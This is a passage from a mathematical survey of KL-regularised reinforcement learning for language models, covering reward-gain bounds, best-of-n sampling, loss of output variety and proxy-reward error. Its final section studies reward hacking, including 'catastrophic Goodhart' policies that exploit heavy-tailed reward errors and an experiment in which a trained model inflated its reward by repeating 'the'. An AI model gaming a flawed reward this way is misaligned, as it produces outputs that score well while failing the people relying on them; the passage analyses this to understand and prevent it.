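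No policy can do better than σ√(2K) unless high rewards are more common under the base policy than a normal distribution would make them. The precise condition is that the reward is sub-Gaussian, meaning that

log E_0[ exp( (r − m)/β ) ] ≤ σ²/(2β²)

for every β, positive or negative, where E_0 is the average over the base policy. Since no policy's penalised score exceeds β log Z, any policy q within a budget of K satisfies

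E_q[r] − m ≤ βK + β · log E_0[ exp( (r − m)/β ) ] ≤ βK + σ²/(2β).

This is true for every positive β, and setting β = σ/√(2K) makes the right-hand side σ√(2K). Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, derives the bound in essentially this way. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, use the same inequality for a model where answers have independent normal rewards. They also construct cases where the best policy comes arbitrarily close to the bound in relative terms when the budget is large and there are enough comparisons to rank the answers.

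As Mroueh points out, a better training algorithm can't exceed this limit, because the bound depends only on the base policy and the reward. A different base policy could raise it. For a reward between 0 and 1, σ can be set to one half, so the gain is at most √(K/2). In the first example of this kind, raising the share of cheerful answers from 50% to 90% required a divergence of 0.368 nats. The bound at that divergence is a gain of 0.43, and the actual gain was 0.40.

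The bound also bears on the observation by Bai and colleagues that reward grows with the square root of the divergence. The earlier derivation explained this only near the base policy, but for normally distributed rewards it holds at every distance. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, present a different law as a refutation of the square root. They show that the tilted policy's gain is exactly

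β · [ KL(π\*‖π0) + KL(π0‖π\*) ].

The identity is correct for any reward and follows from averaging log(π\*/π0) over each policy and subtracting. In the three-answer example at β = 0.5, the divergences are 0.92 and 0.53 nats, and half their sum is the gain of 0.72. But "refutation" is too strong, because for normal rewards both divergences equal K, so the gain is 2βK, and substituting β = σ/√(2K) gives σ√(2K) again.

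### Heavier tails

Suppose instead that high rewards become rare only exponentially, so that the base policy's reward exceeds t with probability exp(−t/c). Each extra c of reward makes an output e times rarer under the base policy, while tilting multiplies its weight by a further exp(c/β). If β is greater than c, this factor is less than e, so high rewards stay rare enough for the tilted policy to exist. Its rewards are also exponentially distributed, with an average of c/(1 − c/β) instead of c. If β is c or less, Z is infinite, the penalised score can rise without limit, and no optimal policy exists.

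Writing G for the gain in average reward, the divergence is

K = G/c − log(1 + G/c).

For large budgets, the logarithm hardly matters and the gain grows roughly in proportion to K. With c = 1, a β of 2 gives a gain of 1 at a divergence of 0.31 nats. Lowering β to 1.1 gives a gain of 10 at 7.6 nats, and lowering it to 1.01 gives a gain of 100 at 95 nats. A small change in β near the critical value can therefore change the policy greatly. The budget form has no such critical point, since there is a best policy for every finite K. Mroueh gives a general bound on the gain for tails of this kind, σ√(2K) + cK, in which the cK term allows the linear growth.

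The table compares gains in units of the base reward's standard deviation:

| Base policy's rewards | Gain at 1 nat | Gain at 4 nats | Gain at 16 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 with probability 10%, otherwise 0 | 1.96 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Normal | 1.41 | 2.83 | 5.66 |
| Exponential | 2.15 | 5.94 | 19.0 |

The right-or-wrong reward exceeds the normally distributed one at first because its rare successes are far above its average. This doesn't contradict the sub-Gaussian bound, because the σ in that bound can be larger than the standard deviation. By 4 nats, the right-or-wrong reward has reached its maximum.

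When the reward's tails are heavier than exponential, Z is infinite for every β, so no tilted policy exists. But a language model with a length limit has only finitely many outputs, so its reward always has a maximum and a tilted policy always exists. For such a model, the unbounded formulas describe how reward grows before the maximum starts to limit it. Heavy tails help if the very high rewards are real, but extreme scores from a learned reward model are often mistakes.

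### Best-of-n

Best-of-n sampling is a much simpler way to shift a policy towards high rewards. It draws n outputs from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. This needs no training and no β, but it still defines a policy, which has its own divergence from the base policy.

Rank every possible output by its reward and let u be the fraction of the base policy's outputs that score no higher. Without ties, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 under the base policy. The best of n draws has a rank below u only if all n do, which happens with probability u^n, so its density at u is n · u^(n−1). The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

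KL = log n + (n − 1) · E[log u] = log n − (n − 1)/n,

since log u averages −1/n for the best of n draws. The reward's scale and distribution don't matter, only the ranking. The divergence grows very slowly. Beyond small n, each further nat requires about 2.7 times as many samples, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000.

For normally distributed rewards, one can compare the gain from best-of-n with the most that any policy could gain at the same divergence:

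| n | KL from base, nats | Gain from best-of-n | Upper bound σ√(2K) | Share of bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 1.03σ | 1.13σ | 91% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.77σ | 1.92σ | 92% |
| 100 | 3.62 | 2.51σ | 2.69σ | 93% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 3.24σ | 3.44σ | 94% |

The tilted policy gains 1.77σ with 1.56 nats of divergence, so best-of-16 uses 0.28 nats more than necessary for the same gain. Best-of-16 is 0.29 nats from the tilted policy that has the same divergence as it does. This distance is the shortfall in reward between the two divided by β, as in the identity for policies that use the whole budget.

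The two policies are similar because both multiply the base probabilities by a factor that rises with reward. For best-of-n the factor is n · u^(n−1), and for the tilted policy it is proportional to exp(r/β). The policies are identical if log u is linear in r. Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026) prove in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* that this is the only such case for single outputs without ties. It requires the reward to have a maximum b and the base policy's shortfall from b to be exponentially distributed. If the average shortfall is s, best-of-n is exactly the tilted policy with β = s/(n − 1).

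However, how close best-of-n comes to optimal depends on the tails of the reward distribution. Best-of-n can't make any output more than n times as likely as before, whereas a tilted policy with the same divergence can make a few very rare outputs common. With exponential tails, best-of-16 gains 2.38c and the tilted policy gains 3.29c at the same 1.84 nats, so best-of-16 achieves only 72% of the possible gain. With 1,000 samples, best-of-n achieves 80%.

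### Ties and repeated outputs

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that log n − (n − 1)/n, which researchers had treated for years as the exact divergence of best-of-n, is only an upper bound. Their counterexample has two equally likely outputs with different rewards. Best-of-16 almost always returns the better output, at a divergence of 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 1.84. As n grows, the formula increases without limit, while the true divergence stays below ln 2.

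The formula is accurate when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n samples. If no output has a base probability above δ and all rewards differ, the formula overstates the divergence by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. For n = 16 and δ of one in a million, that is less than 0.0005 nats, so the error is negligible for long free-form answers. The error can be large for short answers, and Beirami and colleagues propose an estimator that corrects for it using the base probability of the chosen output. The formula never understates the divergence, so plotting reward against it can make best-of-n look less efficient than it is.

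Mroueh explains the inequality by treating the output as a function of its rank. Applying the same function to two random quantities can't increase the KL divergence between them. The divergence decreases if several ranks lead to the same output, so the formula is exact when each rank leads to a different one.

With a right-or-wrong reward, many outputs tie, but best-of-n is exactly optimal at its true divergence if it breaks ties at random. Correct outputs then keep the same proportions relative to each other as in the base policy, and so do incorrect outputs, which are returned only when every sample fails. Only the success rate changes, as in a tilted policy. From a base success rate of 10%, best-of-16 succeeds 81% of the time at a divergence of 1.42 nats, and is identical to the tilted policy with β = 0.27. As n grows, best-of-n approaches the filtered policy and its divergence approaches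 2.3 nats.

### Long responses

Yang and colleagues prove that best-of-n and the tilted policy become equivalent for long outputs, under two strong assumptions. The model draws each of the m tokens independently from the same distribution, regardless of what came before. The reward is the sum of a fixed score for each token. If the budget is δ nats per token and n = exp(mδ), then

(1/m) · KL(best-of-n‖tilted) → 0 as m grows.

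The argument is based on how often each token appears. If p is the base policy's token distribution, the base policy produces a text of m tokens whose frequencies match another distribution φ with probability roughly exp(−m · KL(φ‖p)). Among exp(mδ) samples, one can therefore expect to find frequencies up to δ nats from p, but hardly any beyond. The best sample has the highest-reward frequencies within that limit, which are those of the tilted policy. The policy of choosing the best sample therefore earns the same reward per token as the tilted policy. Any policy within budget that nearly matches the optimal reward must be close to the tilted policy, so the two policies are also close in KL divergence.

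Language models don't generate tokens independently, so Balasundaram and Rameshwar relax the independence assumption. In their model, each token can depend on a fixed number of preceding ones, and the reward sums scores for neighbouring contexts instead of single tokens. They show that the equivalence still holds with n = exp(mδ). The tilted policy also keeps a simple form, in which each token depends on a limited context and the probabilities barely change from one position to the next, except near the end of the text.

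The second assumption is harder to relax. A penalty on repeated words decomposes into local scores, but a reward for a correct proof or for a summary that includes the main point does not. The theorems also require outputs that are long compared with the model's memory, but a modern model can draw on its entire response. Finally, the theorems limit only the divergence per token, and a difference of 0.001 nats per token adds up to 10 nats over 10,000 tokens.

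The theorems also do not make best-of-n a practical substitute for training at a fixed divergence per token. At 0.01 nats per token, a response of 1,000 tokens requires e^10, or about 22,000, samples. At 0.1 nats per token, it requires e^100. For smaller problems, numerical checks by Yang and colleagues suggest that best-of-n closely matches the tilted policy well before any limit is reached. With randomly generated base policies and rewards over more than 1,000 possible outputs, best-of-n stayed within 0.01 nats of the tilted policy for every n up to 1,000. With fewer than 10 outputs, it stayed within 0.5 nats.

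### Real models and the optimum

Monteiro Paes and colleagues measured how close best-of-n, PPO and GRPO come to the highest possible reward at each divergence. They calculated the optimum by drawing 10,000 responses per prompt from the base model and reweighting them by exp(r/β), much as Ziegler and colleagues had done. They tested a 1-billion-parameter model on summarising Reddit posts and a 7-billion-parameter model on responding safely to harmful prompts. Best-of-n, with n up to 10,000, was on or near the optimum throughout. PPO and GRPO earned much less reward at every divergence tested, even in the best run from a broad search over training settings.

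When the optimal policy is estimated by reweighting 10,000 samples, the estimated divergence can't exceed ln 10,000, or about 9.2 nats, which it reaches when one sample has all the weight. The estimate also leaves out responses too rare to appear among the samples. Fewer than 1,000 samples per prompt were usually enough for larger values of β, but the estimates converged slowly when β was small.

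Monteiro Paes and colleagues take the gap as a sign of a structural limitation in current reinforcement learning. Their evidence for the gap is good, but their explanation is less certain. Their data points for PPO and GRPO are checkpoints from training runs, and Ziegler and colleagues found a similar gap that mostly closed with longer training. A trained policy also produces each answer with a single sample, whereas best-of-n achieves its efficiency by drawing n samples every time someone uses the model.

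## Why do trained policies lose variety?

Trained models often end up producing only a few different outputs. In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a model to write mathematical proofs, and all 16 proofs they sampled for one problem were identical. In theory, lowering β shouldn't remove any correct answers, because the tilted policy approaches the filtered policy, which keeps every top-scoring output in its base proportion.

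### Higher accuracy, fewer solved problems

Researchers usually measure this loss of variety with pass@k, the share of problems a model solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 10% of the time, and after training it always solves 50 of them and never solves the other 50. Then pass@1 rises from 10% to 50%, while pass@256 falls from almost 100% to 50%.

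*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern in reasoning models. Models trained with reinforcement learning solved more problems than their base models when given one attempt, but fewer when given many. Kruszewski and colleagues found it too in a 7-billion-parameter model that writes proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check. They trained the model on about 10,000 problems and gave it 256 attempts at each of 200 others. GRPO without a KL penalty raised pass@1 from 55.3% to 70.0% but lowered pass@256 from 86.5% to 81.0%, a net loss of 11 problems. The base model was already ahead at 16 attempts.

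With a right-or-wrong reward, the tilted policy can't explain this decline. Tilting multiplies the odds of success by exp(1/β), so the success probability p rises on every problem the base policy sometimes solves, and so does pass@k for every k. Zhou (2026) draws the same conclusion in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*. If coverage falls below the base model's, training has not reached the tilted policy. The objective could still reduce variety among good answers to the same prompt.

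### Does the objective ask for collapse?

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the training objective itself causes the loss of variety. Tilting the base policy multiplies the odds between two answers by exp(reward gap/β). If the base policy gives both answers equally often and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at β = 0.01 the higher-scoring answer becomes e^10, or about 22,000, times as likely. At β = 0.001, the factor is above 10^43. Keeping the two answers within a ratio of 10 to 1 would take a β of at least 0.043. A learned reward model can easily score two equally good answers 0.1 apart, and at these smaller values of β, perfect training would almost eliminate the lower-scoring one. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to reward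 maximisation itself, which the KL penalty only counteracts.

The same factor predicts when a policy will switch from one answer to another. In a simulation by GX-Chen and colleagues, one good answer had a reward of 0.75 and another had a reward of 1 but was 6.7 times rarer under the base policy. The two should be equally likely at β = 0.25/ln 6.7, or about 0.13. The trained policy switched its preference between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

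When rewards are equal, the argument is weaker. The tilted policy then keeps the base policy's odds at every β, so a rare correct answer stays rare relative to a common one. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a second cause of collapse, but it only means that training neither adds nor removes variety among correct answers. In *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity*, Nicolicioiu, Pezeshki and Courville (2026) simulated a choice among 100 actions with two equally rewarded groups. GRPO kept both groups at every positive β they tried. A different method, in which a model learns from a copy of itself that has seen a correct answer, kept only one group at every β. The optimal policy for that method can favour correct answers that are already common, so the objective itself reduces variety.

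GX-Chen and colleagues also trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to output either 1 or 2 at random. Either number earned a reward of 1 if it was in the right format. All but one of the ordinary runs ended up giving only one number, usually 1, which the base policy already preferred. The tilted policy would have kept the base policy's ratio of 1s to 2s. Unless the base policy almost never gave a 2, these runs lost more variety than the objective required.

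Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the target. If z is the good answer that the base policy gives most often, MARA sets the reward of every good answer y to

r(z) + β · log( π0(z)/π0(y) ).

Tilting then multiplies π0(y) by π0(z)/π0(y), so every good answer ends up equally likely. With this change, many runs gave 1 and 2 about equally often. The adjustment is no stronger than the KL penalty, since both scale with β, so this result supports the view that the target matters. The evidence from open-ended questions is mixed. On a second reward model not used in training, MARA's answers scored 1.45, against 1.32 for GRPO's. The average number of distinct answers rose from 3.96 to 4.14, but this increase was smaller than the standard error, and a measure of variety in meaning fell slightly.

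### When the network can't represent the target

Dymetman attributes the loss of variety to the difference between the filtered policy and the policies that a network can represent. To follow the filtered policy, a model must adjust the probability of each token according to how likely the base policy is to finish correctly after it, and it must predict this at every branch of every possible answer. Always writing the same correct answer is easier, because the model only has to memorise one token at each position. Dymetman cites proofs that for some simple checkers, no model that writes token by token can match the filtered policy.

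His earlier example, in which three of five outputs are correct, shows what training prefers in that case. The table compares four candidate policies by their penalised score, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer:

| Policy | Three correct answers | Total correct | KL from base, nats | Score at β = 0.2 | Score at β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 20%, 44%, 36% | 100% | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.993 |
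| Nearly filtered | 19%, 41%, 33% | 93% | 0.44 | 0.84 | 0.926 |
| Lopsided | 5%, 5%, 88% | 98% | 1.22 | 0.74 | 0.968 |
| Single answer | 100%, 0%, 0% | 100% | 2.30 | 0.54 | 0.977 |

The filtered policy scores highest in both columns. If the network can't represent it, the best of the other three is the nearly filtered policy at β = 0.2 and the single answer at β = 0.01. Giving up variety raises the score whenever the gain in accuracy exceeds β times the additional divergence. Moving from the nearly filtered policy to the single answer adds 7 percentage points of accuracy and 1.86 nats of divergence, so it raises the score once β is below 0.038. At β = 0.001, a gain of a tenth of a percentage point offsets a whole nat of divergence.

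Dymetman then optimised a very small model that writes one token at a time. Each output has three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, and is correct if the first token equals the last. Nine of the 27 possible outputs are correct, and the base policy produces a correct one 35% of the time. The trained policy chooses each token based only on the previous one, so its choice of the last token does not depend directly on the first.

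At β = 0.5, the trained policy spread its probability over about 19 outputs. At β = 0.2, it gave 97% to 000, 111 and 222, which it can produce by repeating the previous token. At β = 0.1, it gave 97% to 000 alone. The filtered policy gives about half of its probability to the six correct outputs that don't repeat a token, but the trained policy gave them at most about 3% at the two lower values of β.

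Dymetman points out that the same kind of model can stay much closer to the filtered policy, π_f. However, the one that minimizes KL(π_f‖π) is correct only 39% of the time, hardly more often than the base policy. A developer who needs correct answers would reasonably prefer the policy that repeats tokens.

The model's limited memory explains the move to three outputs, but not the final collapse onto one. A policy can choose its first token at random and then repeat it, which keeps all three outputs and never makes a mistake. This policy is closer to the base policy than one that always gives 000, so it scores higher at every positive β, but the optimisation did not find it. Dymetman reports a similar failure with a model that conditions on both earlier tokens and can represent the filtered policy exactly. The policy still collapsed at small β when optimisation started from the base policy.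 Starting from the solution for a moderate β reduced the collapse substantially.

### How training favours common answers

Gradient ascent can cause this kind of collapse even without sampling noise. A network computes a score θ, called a logit, for each option and makes its probability proportional to w = exp(θ). If each answer has its own logit, gradient ascent on the average reward changes the logits at the rate

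dθ(y)/dt = π(y) · ( r(y) − E[r] ).

Two correct answers have the same reward, but the factor π(y) gives the more common one larger updates. Suppose the base policy gives correct answer A 20% of the time, correct answer B 10% and an incorrect answer 70%, and w starts equal to these probabilities. Under the rule above, 1/w falls equally fast for both correct answers, so 1/w_B − 1/w_A stays at its initial value of 5. The ratio w_A/w_B therefore equals 1 + 5w_A, which grows as long as training continues. The ratio starts at 2, reaches 5 when the policy is 90% accurate and 14 when it is 99% accurate. A KL penalty pulls it back towards 2 with a strength proportional to β.

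Sampling adds to this effect. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) proves that correct answers with a high base probability are more likely to be reinforced and then receive disproportionately large updates. Zhou considers problems that the base policy rarely solves. If the policy succeeds on 1% of attempts, a group of eight contains no correct answer 92% of the time, and GRPO then learns almost nothing from that problem. Meanwhile, updates from easier problems change the same network and may make the rare solution even rarer before training samples it.

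Zhou tested a remedy based on this account, an algorithm that draws eight answers to each problem from the base policy. If at least one is correct, it trains on the problem as usual. Otherwise, it applies only a KL penalty. Across three runs on competition mathematics, this gave higher pass@1 and better coverage with many attempts than ordinary GRPO. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) also finds that the harm comes mostly from problems the model already solves. Restricting updates to problems with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's. Restricting them to problems with more successes could lower it, and the drop grew with the number of successes. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) uses a teacher's guidance on a few problems near the limit of the model's ability, so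 that some attempts succeed. This improves pass@256 more consistently than ordinary training.

### Rewarding coverage

Kruszewski and colleagues keep the filtered policy as the target but change how they measure the distance to it. They use α-divergences, which range from KL(π_f‖π) as α approaches 0 to KL(π‖π_f) as α approaches 1. KL(π_f‖π) is large when the policy neglects any correct answer that the filtered policy gives often. In training, each answer earns

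( π_f(y)/π(y) )^(1−α) − 1,

up to a maximum of 10. Incorrect answers earn −1. At α = 0.25, a correct answer that the policy gives a tenth as often as the filtered policy does earns 4.6, and one that it gives in the right proportion earns 0. At α = 0.999, the two earn almost the same, as in ordinary reinforcement learning.

The results on the 200 Lean problems show a trade-off between accuracy and coverage:

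| Training | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.3% | 86.5% |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 70.0% | 81.0% |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 60.7% | 87.0% |
| α = 0.25 | 62.0% | 88.5% |
| α = 0.9 | 67.0% | 86.0% |
| α = 0.999 | 71.7% | 81.5% |

All three α runs have the same target, yet coverage falls by 7 points as α rises. This is good evidence that the approximation causes the loss, as Kruszewski and colleagues also conclude. It is still unclear whether the network's limits or the path of training matter more, which they suggest testing by raising α gradually during training. The advantage over a strong KL penalty is small, since 88.5% and 87.0% differ by three problems.

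In the run with β = 0.1, the trained policy was also far from its target. The tilt for that β multiplies the odds of success by 22,000, so if the base policy solves a problem 1% of the time, the trained policy should solve it 99.6% of the time. Actual pass@1 was 60.7%. Some shortfall is expected because the test problems weren't in the training set, but the policy is so far from the optimum that the formula for the optimum is of little use in predicting its behavior.

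Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) and *Beyond Mode Collapse* also propose replacing the usual divergence. Their proposals differ from reversing the ordinary penalty to KL(π0‖π), which measures distance from the base policy instead of the filtered one. GX-Chen and colleagues found that reversing the penalty didn't prevent collapse by itself. Yao and colleagues found that the reversed penalty worked less well than KL(π‖π0) for mathematics, probably because it kept the policy more random than was useful.

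### Reward budgeting

*Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (Jia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives each problem a fixed total reward. If k of the G attempts at a problem are correct, each correct attempt receives a share proportional to 1/k. A single correct attempt therefore receives the whole reward, while each correct attempt on an easy problem receives little.

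They prove that the expected update follows the gradient of an objective with diminishing returns. If each correct attempt earns exactly 1/k and nothing is subtracted as a baseline, a short calculation shows that this gradient is

∇p · ( 1 − (1 − p)^G )/p,

where p is the success rate on the problem. This is the gradient of pass@1 + pass@2/2 + … + pass@G/G, so reward budgeting also rewards coverage. With eight attempts, raising the success rate by a given amount counts almost eight times as much on a problem that the model solves 1% of the time as on one that it nearly always solves.

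Reward budgeting improved several training methods on Qwen3-8B and Llama3.2-3B-Instruct. The largest gains were 12.5 points on AMC23, a set of competition problems, and 10 points on the 2024 and 2025 AIME. Ten points on an AIME is three more problems out of 30.

Jia and colleagues explain these gains by the ratio of the reward gap to β, which determines how strongly the target favours correct answers. They trained Qwen3-8B with ratios of 200, 2,000 and 5,000. Accuracy levelled off sooner at higher ratios, but the lowest ratio led to lower final accuracy, so weakening the reward everywhere isn't a solution. Adding randomness wasn't a solution either, as two kinds of bonus for it during the first 500 training steps gave no lasting improvement after another 500 steps without them.

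With right-or-wrong rewards, the size of the reward gap doesn't affect the odds between correct answers in the tilted policy, which is the target of training. The benefit of reward budgeting therefore fits better with an explanation based on how training distributes updates among problems than with one based on the target. However, the gains are in accuracy, and the policy's randomness often fell as accuracy rose, so they don't show that its answers became more varied.

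## What happens at large divergence when the reward is wrong?

To study what errors in the reward do, write the reward used in training, called the proxy reward, as

U = V + X,

where V is the true reward and X is the error. Training that raises U favours outputs that are really better, but also outputs that the proxy overrates. How much of each it finds depends mainly on how common extreme values of V and X are under the base policy, and on whether the two are related.

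### Independent errors with light tails

Suppose that V and X are independent under the base policy and that both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ = 1. U then has a standard deviation of √2, so with a budget of K = 8 nats the optimal policy raises it by √2 · √16, or 5.7. Tilting multiplies an output's probability by

exp(U/β) = exp(V/β) · exp(X/β).

Because V and X are independent, the two factors act separately. V shifts exactly as it would at the same β if the proxy had no error, and X shifts by the same amount. Each rises by 2.8 and accounts for 4 of the 8 nats. With a perfect reward, the full 8 nats would have raised V by 4.

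For other variances, the true reward gains

σ_V² · √(2K) / √(σ_V² + σ_X²).

If the error's standard deviation is three times that of the true reward, 8 nats of divergence raise the proxy by 12.6 but the true reward by only 1.3. Most of the proxy's gain is error, but with this kind of error the true reward never falls as the divergence budget grows.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove a more general version in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If V and X are independent and light-tailed and V has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as β falls to zero. This happens because, in the factorisation above, lowering β keeps strengthening the tilt on V regardless of X.

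The theorem's conclusion that more optimisation always helps requires errors whose tails are lighter than any exponential, as normal tails are. This condition is slightly stronger than "light-tailed", which usually includes exponential tails. As shown earlier, if the error exceeds t with probability exp(−t/c), no tilted policy exists once β falls to c. The mean of a normally distributed V can then rise by at most σ_V²/c, however large the KL budget. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, found the same plateau when they modelled optimisation as keeping only outputs whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If V is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential with mean 1, raising the threshold lifts the average true reward from 0.50 to 0.58, where it stays.

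### Heavy-tailed errors

If the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no divergence. Kwa and colleagues prove this for every heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. Their construction makes errors above a high threshold t more likely and leaves all other proportions unchanged.

Suppose that the error follows a Pareto distribution with P(X > t) = 1/t² for t above 1. Errors above t then average 2t. Raising the probability of exceeding t from 1/t² to 10/t therefore adds about (10/t) · 2t = 20 to the average error, whatever the threshold. The divergence is that between two biased coins:

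KL = (10/t) · log(10t) + (1 − 10/t) · log( (1 − 10/t)/(1 − 1/t²) ).

| Threshold t | Base probability of exceeding t | New probability | Rise in average error | KL from base, nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 | 19.8 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 100 | 20.0 | 0.082 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 20.0 | 0.0105 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in a trillion | 1 in 100,000 | 20.0 | 0.00015 |

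The gain can exceed 20. With t = 100 million and a new probability of 1,000/t, the average error rises by 2,000 at a KL divergence of 0.00024 nats.

The same calculation shows why the boundary lies at exponential tails. Adding a fixed amount to the average reward means raising the probability that X > t to about a/t, for some constant a, which requires a KL divergence of roughly (a/t) · log(1/P(X > t)). With a normal tail, the logarithm grows like t², so the required divergence grows with t. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so the divergence approaches a positive constant. With a heavier tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence falls to zero.

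Such a policy gains almost no true reward if V is light-tailed. For a normal V with σ = 1, the earlier bound σ√(2K) limits the change in true reward to 0.15 in either direction at 0.0105 nats. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Despite the name, the theorem shows only that the policy is no better than the base policy. The policy can do damage if the true reward has a heavy lower tail. If every unit of error were accompanied by a loss of half a unit of true reward, the policy in the third row would raise the proxy by 10 and lower the true reward by 10.

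In 999 answers out of 1,000, that policy behaves like the base policy, so a small sample of its outputs might look normal. But training is unlikely to find that policy by chance, because the base policy produces such an error only about once in 100 million samples. A reward above 10,000 would also stand out in the training records.

No tilted policy exists in this example, because exp(x/β) eventually outgrows any power of x and makes Z infinite for every β. A KL budget doesn't help either, since expected reward is unbounded under any positive budget.

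### When the reward has a maximum

A length limit gives a language model's reward a maximum, so Kwa and colleagues' theorem doesn't strictly apply. A low maximum solves the problem. By the earlier bound, a reward between 0 and 1 can gain at most 0.07 at a divergence of 0.0105 nats. But the problem can remain in practice if the maximum is very high.

Suppose that one output in a trillion triggers a bug that adds a million to the reward, and that V is independent of the bug and normal with σ = 1. Without the bug, the optimal policy under a KL limit of half a nat would raise average V by 1. With the bug, the optimal policy triggers it in 2.2% of outputs, which raises the average reward by about 22,000. The β that matches this limit is about 42,000, so average V rises by only about 1/42,000. Almost all of the divergence comes from triggering the bug, because that adds far more reward per nat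 than improving V does.

Kwa and colleagues reach the same conclusion with a less formal model, in which a system can adjust how good its answers are, how often it exploits the error, and how severely it does so. They think a cap on KL divergence, or a controller that targets a fixed KL, would probably leave the true reward near its starting value.

A fixed penalty gives a different result in the same example. At β = 1, the policy triggers the bug in practically every answer, at a divergence of 28.1 nats, but V also rises by 1. Kwa and colleagues point out that the low-divergence failures are only one family of high-scoring policies, and they expect a fixed penalty is more likely to let both reward and divergence grow, which could let the true reward grow too. That favourable case depends on independence, because answers that exploit the bug must be as good as any others.

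To see the failure in training, Kwa and colleagues added an artificial heavy-tailed error to a reward model's score, based on how often a response contained the word "the". They then trained a 1-billion-parameter model with PPO, using an adaptive KL controller with a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later responses consisted mostly of "the", and the proxy reward passed a billion. The policy hacked the reward despite the KL controller, though not in the nearly invisible way the theorem describes, since these responses are obviously far from the base policy's. Kwa and colleagues note that clipping the reward would have prevented the hacking.

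Clipping the reward has a drawback when real outcomes are heavy-tailed. For example, a stock-trading agent whose reward had a floor would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

### Thresholds and best-of-n

The same failure can occur without a KL penalty. Kwa and colleagues also model optimisation as keeping only outputs with U above a threshold. If the error's tail is sufficiently heavier than that of an independent true reward, the average V among these outputs returns to its base value as the threshold rises. A very high score then almost always comes from a huge error, so it is not evidence of a high V. With the Pareto error and a standard normal V, outputs with U above 20 have an average V of about 0.1, and those above 200 about 0.01. With normal errors, a very high score most likely comes from V and X both being large.

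They tested this by simulating best-of-n with up to 65,536 samples. When the error was normal, the true reward kept rising. With moderately heavy tails, it usually rose at first and began to fall somewhere between 100 and 1,000 samples, or 3.6 to 5.9 nats of KL divergence. With a Lévy distribution, which has an extremely heavy tail, the true reward never rose much above zero. Moderate optimisation can therefore be better than either none or a great deal when the error is heavy-tailed.

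### Errors related to the true reward

Independence is the least realistic assumption in these results. A reward model's errors can vary more on bad answers than on good ones, or the model can overrate the features that make an answer bad. In measurements discussed in the next section, Gao and colleagues saw true reward fall at large divergence. Kwa and colleagues suggest that a lack of independence explains this fall, although the reward models they examined themselves appeared light-tailed.

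Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study the case where V and X are jointly normal with covariance c. For large values of U, the true reward accounts for a share

(σ_V² + c) / (σ_V² + σ_X² + 2c)

of the proxy's increase. They show that V keeps rising if its variance exceeds the error's. Otherwise the share can be negative. With variances of 1 and 4 and a covariance of −1.5, V falls by 0.25 for every unit that U gains. But U and V would then be negatively correlated from the start, which a developer could detect by checking samples from the base policy. A jointly normal error can't make the true reward rise and then fall, because the share is the same at every divergence.

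Other kinds of dependence can make best-of-n fail at large n, even with normal tails. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) considers answers that are either correct or wrong, with normally distributed scores in each group. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more, best-of-n improves at first as n grows, but eventually it almost always picks a wrong answer.

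The tilted policy follows the same pattern. If the mean scores differ by g and the wrong answers' variance is larger by d, tilting multiplies the odds of a correct answer by

exp( g/β − d/(2β²) ).

At large β the difference in means dominates, and at small β the difference in variances does. Suppose that half of the base policy's answers are correct, with a mean score of 1 and a variance of 1, and that wrong answers have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.5:

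| β | KL from base, nats | Average proxy reward | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| base policy | 0 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.65 | 1.8 | 68% |
| 0.5 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 73% |
| 0.25 | 10 | 5.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 17.5 | 7.2 | 22% |
| 0.1 | 76 | 15 | 0.00003% |

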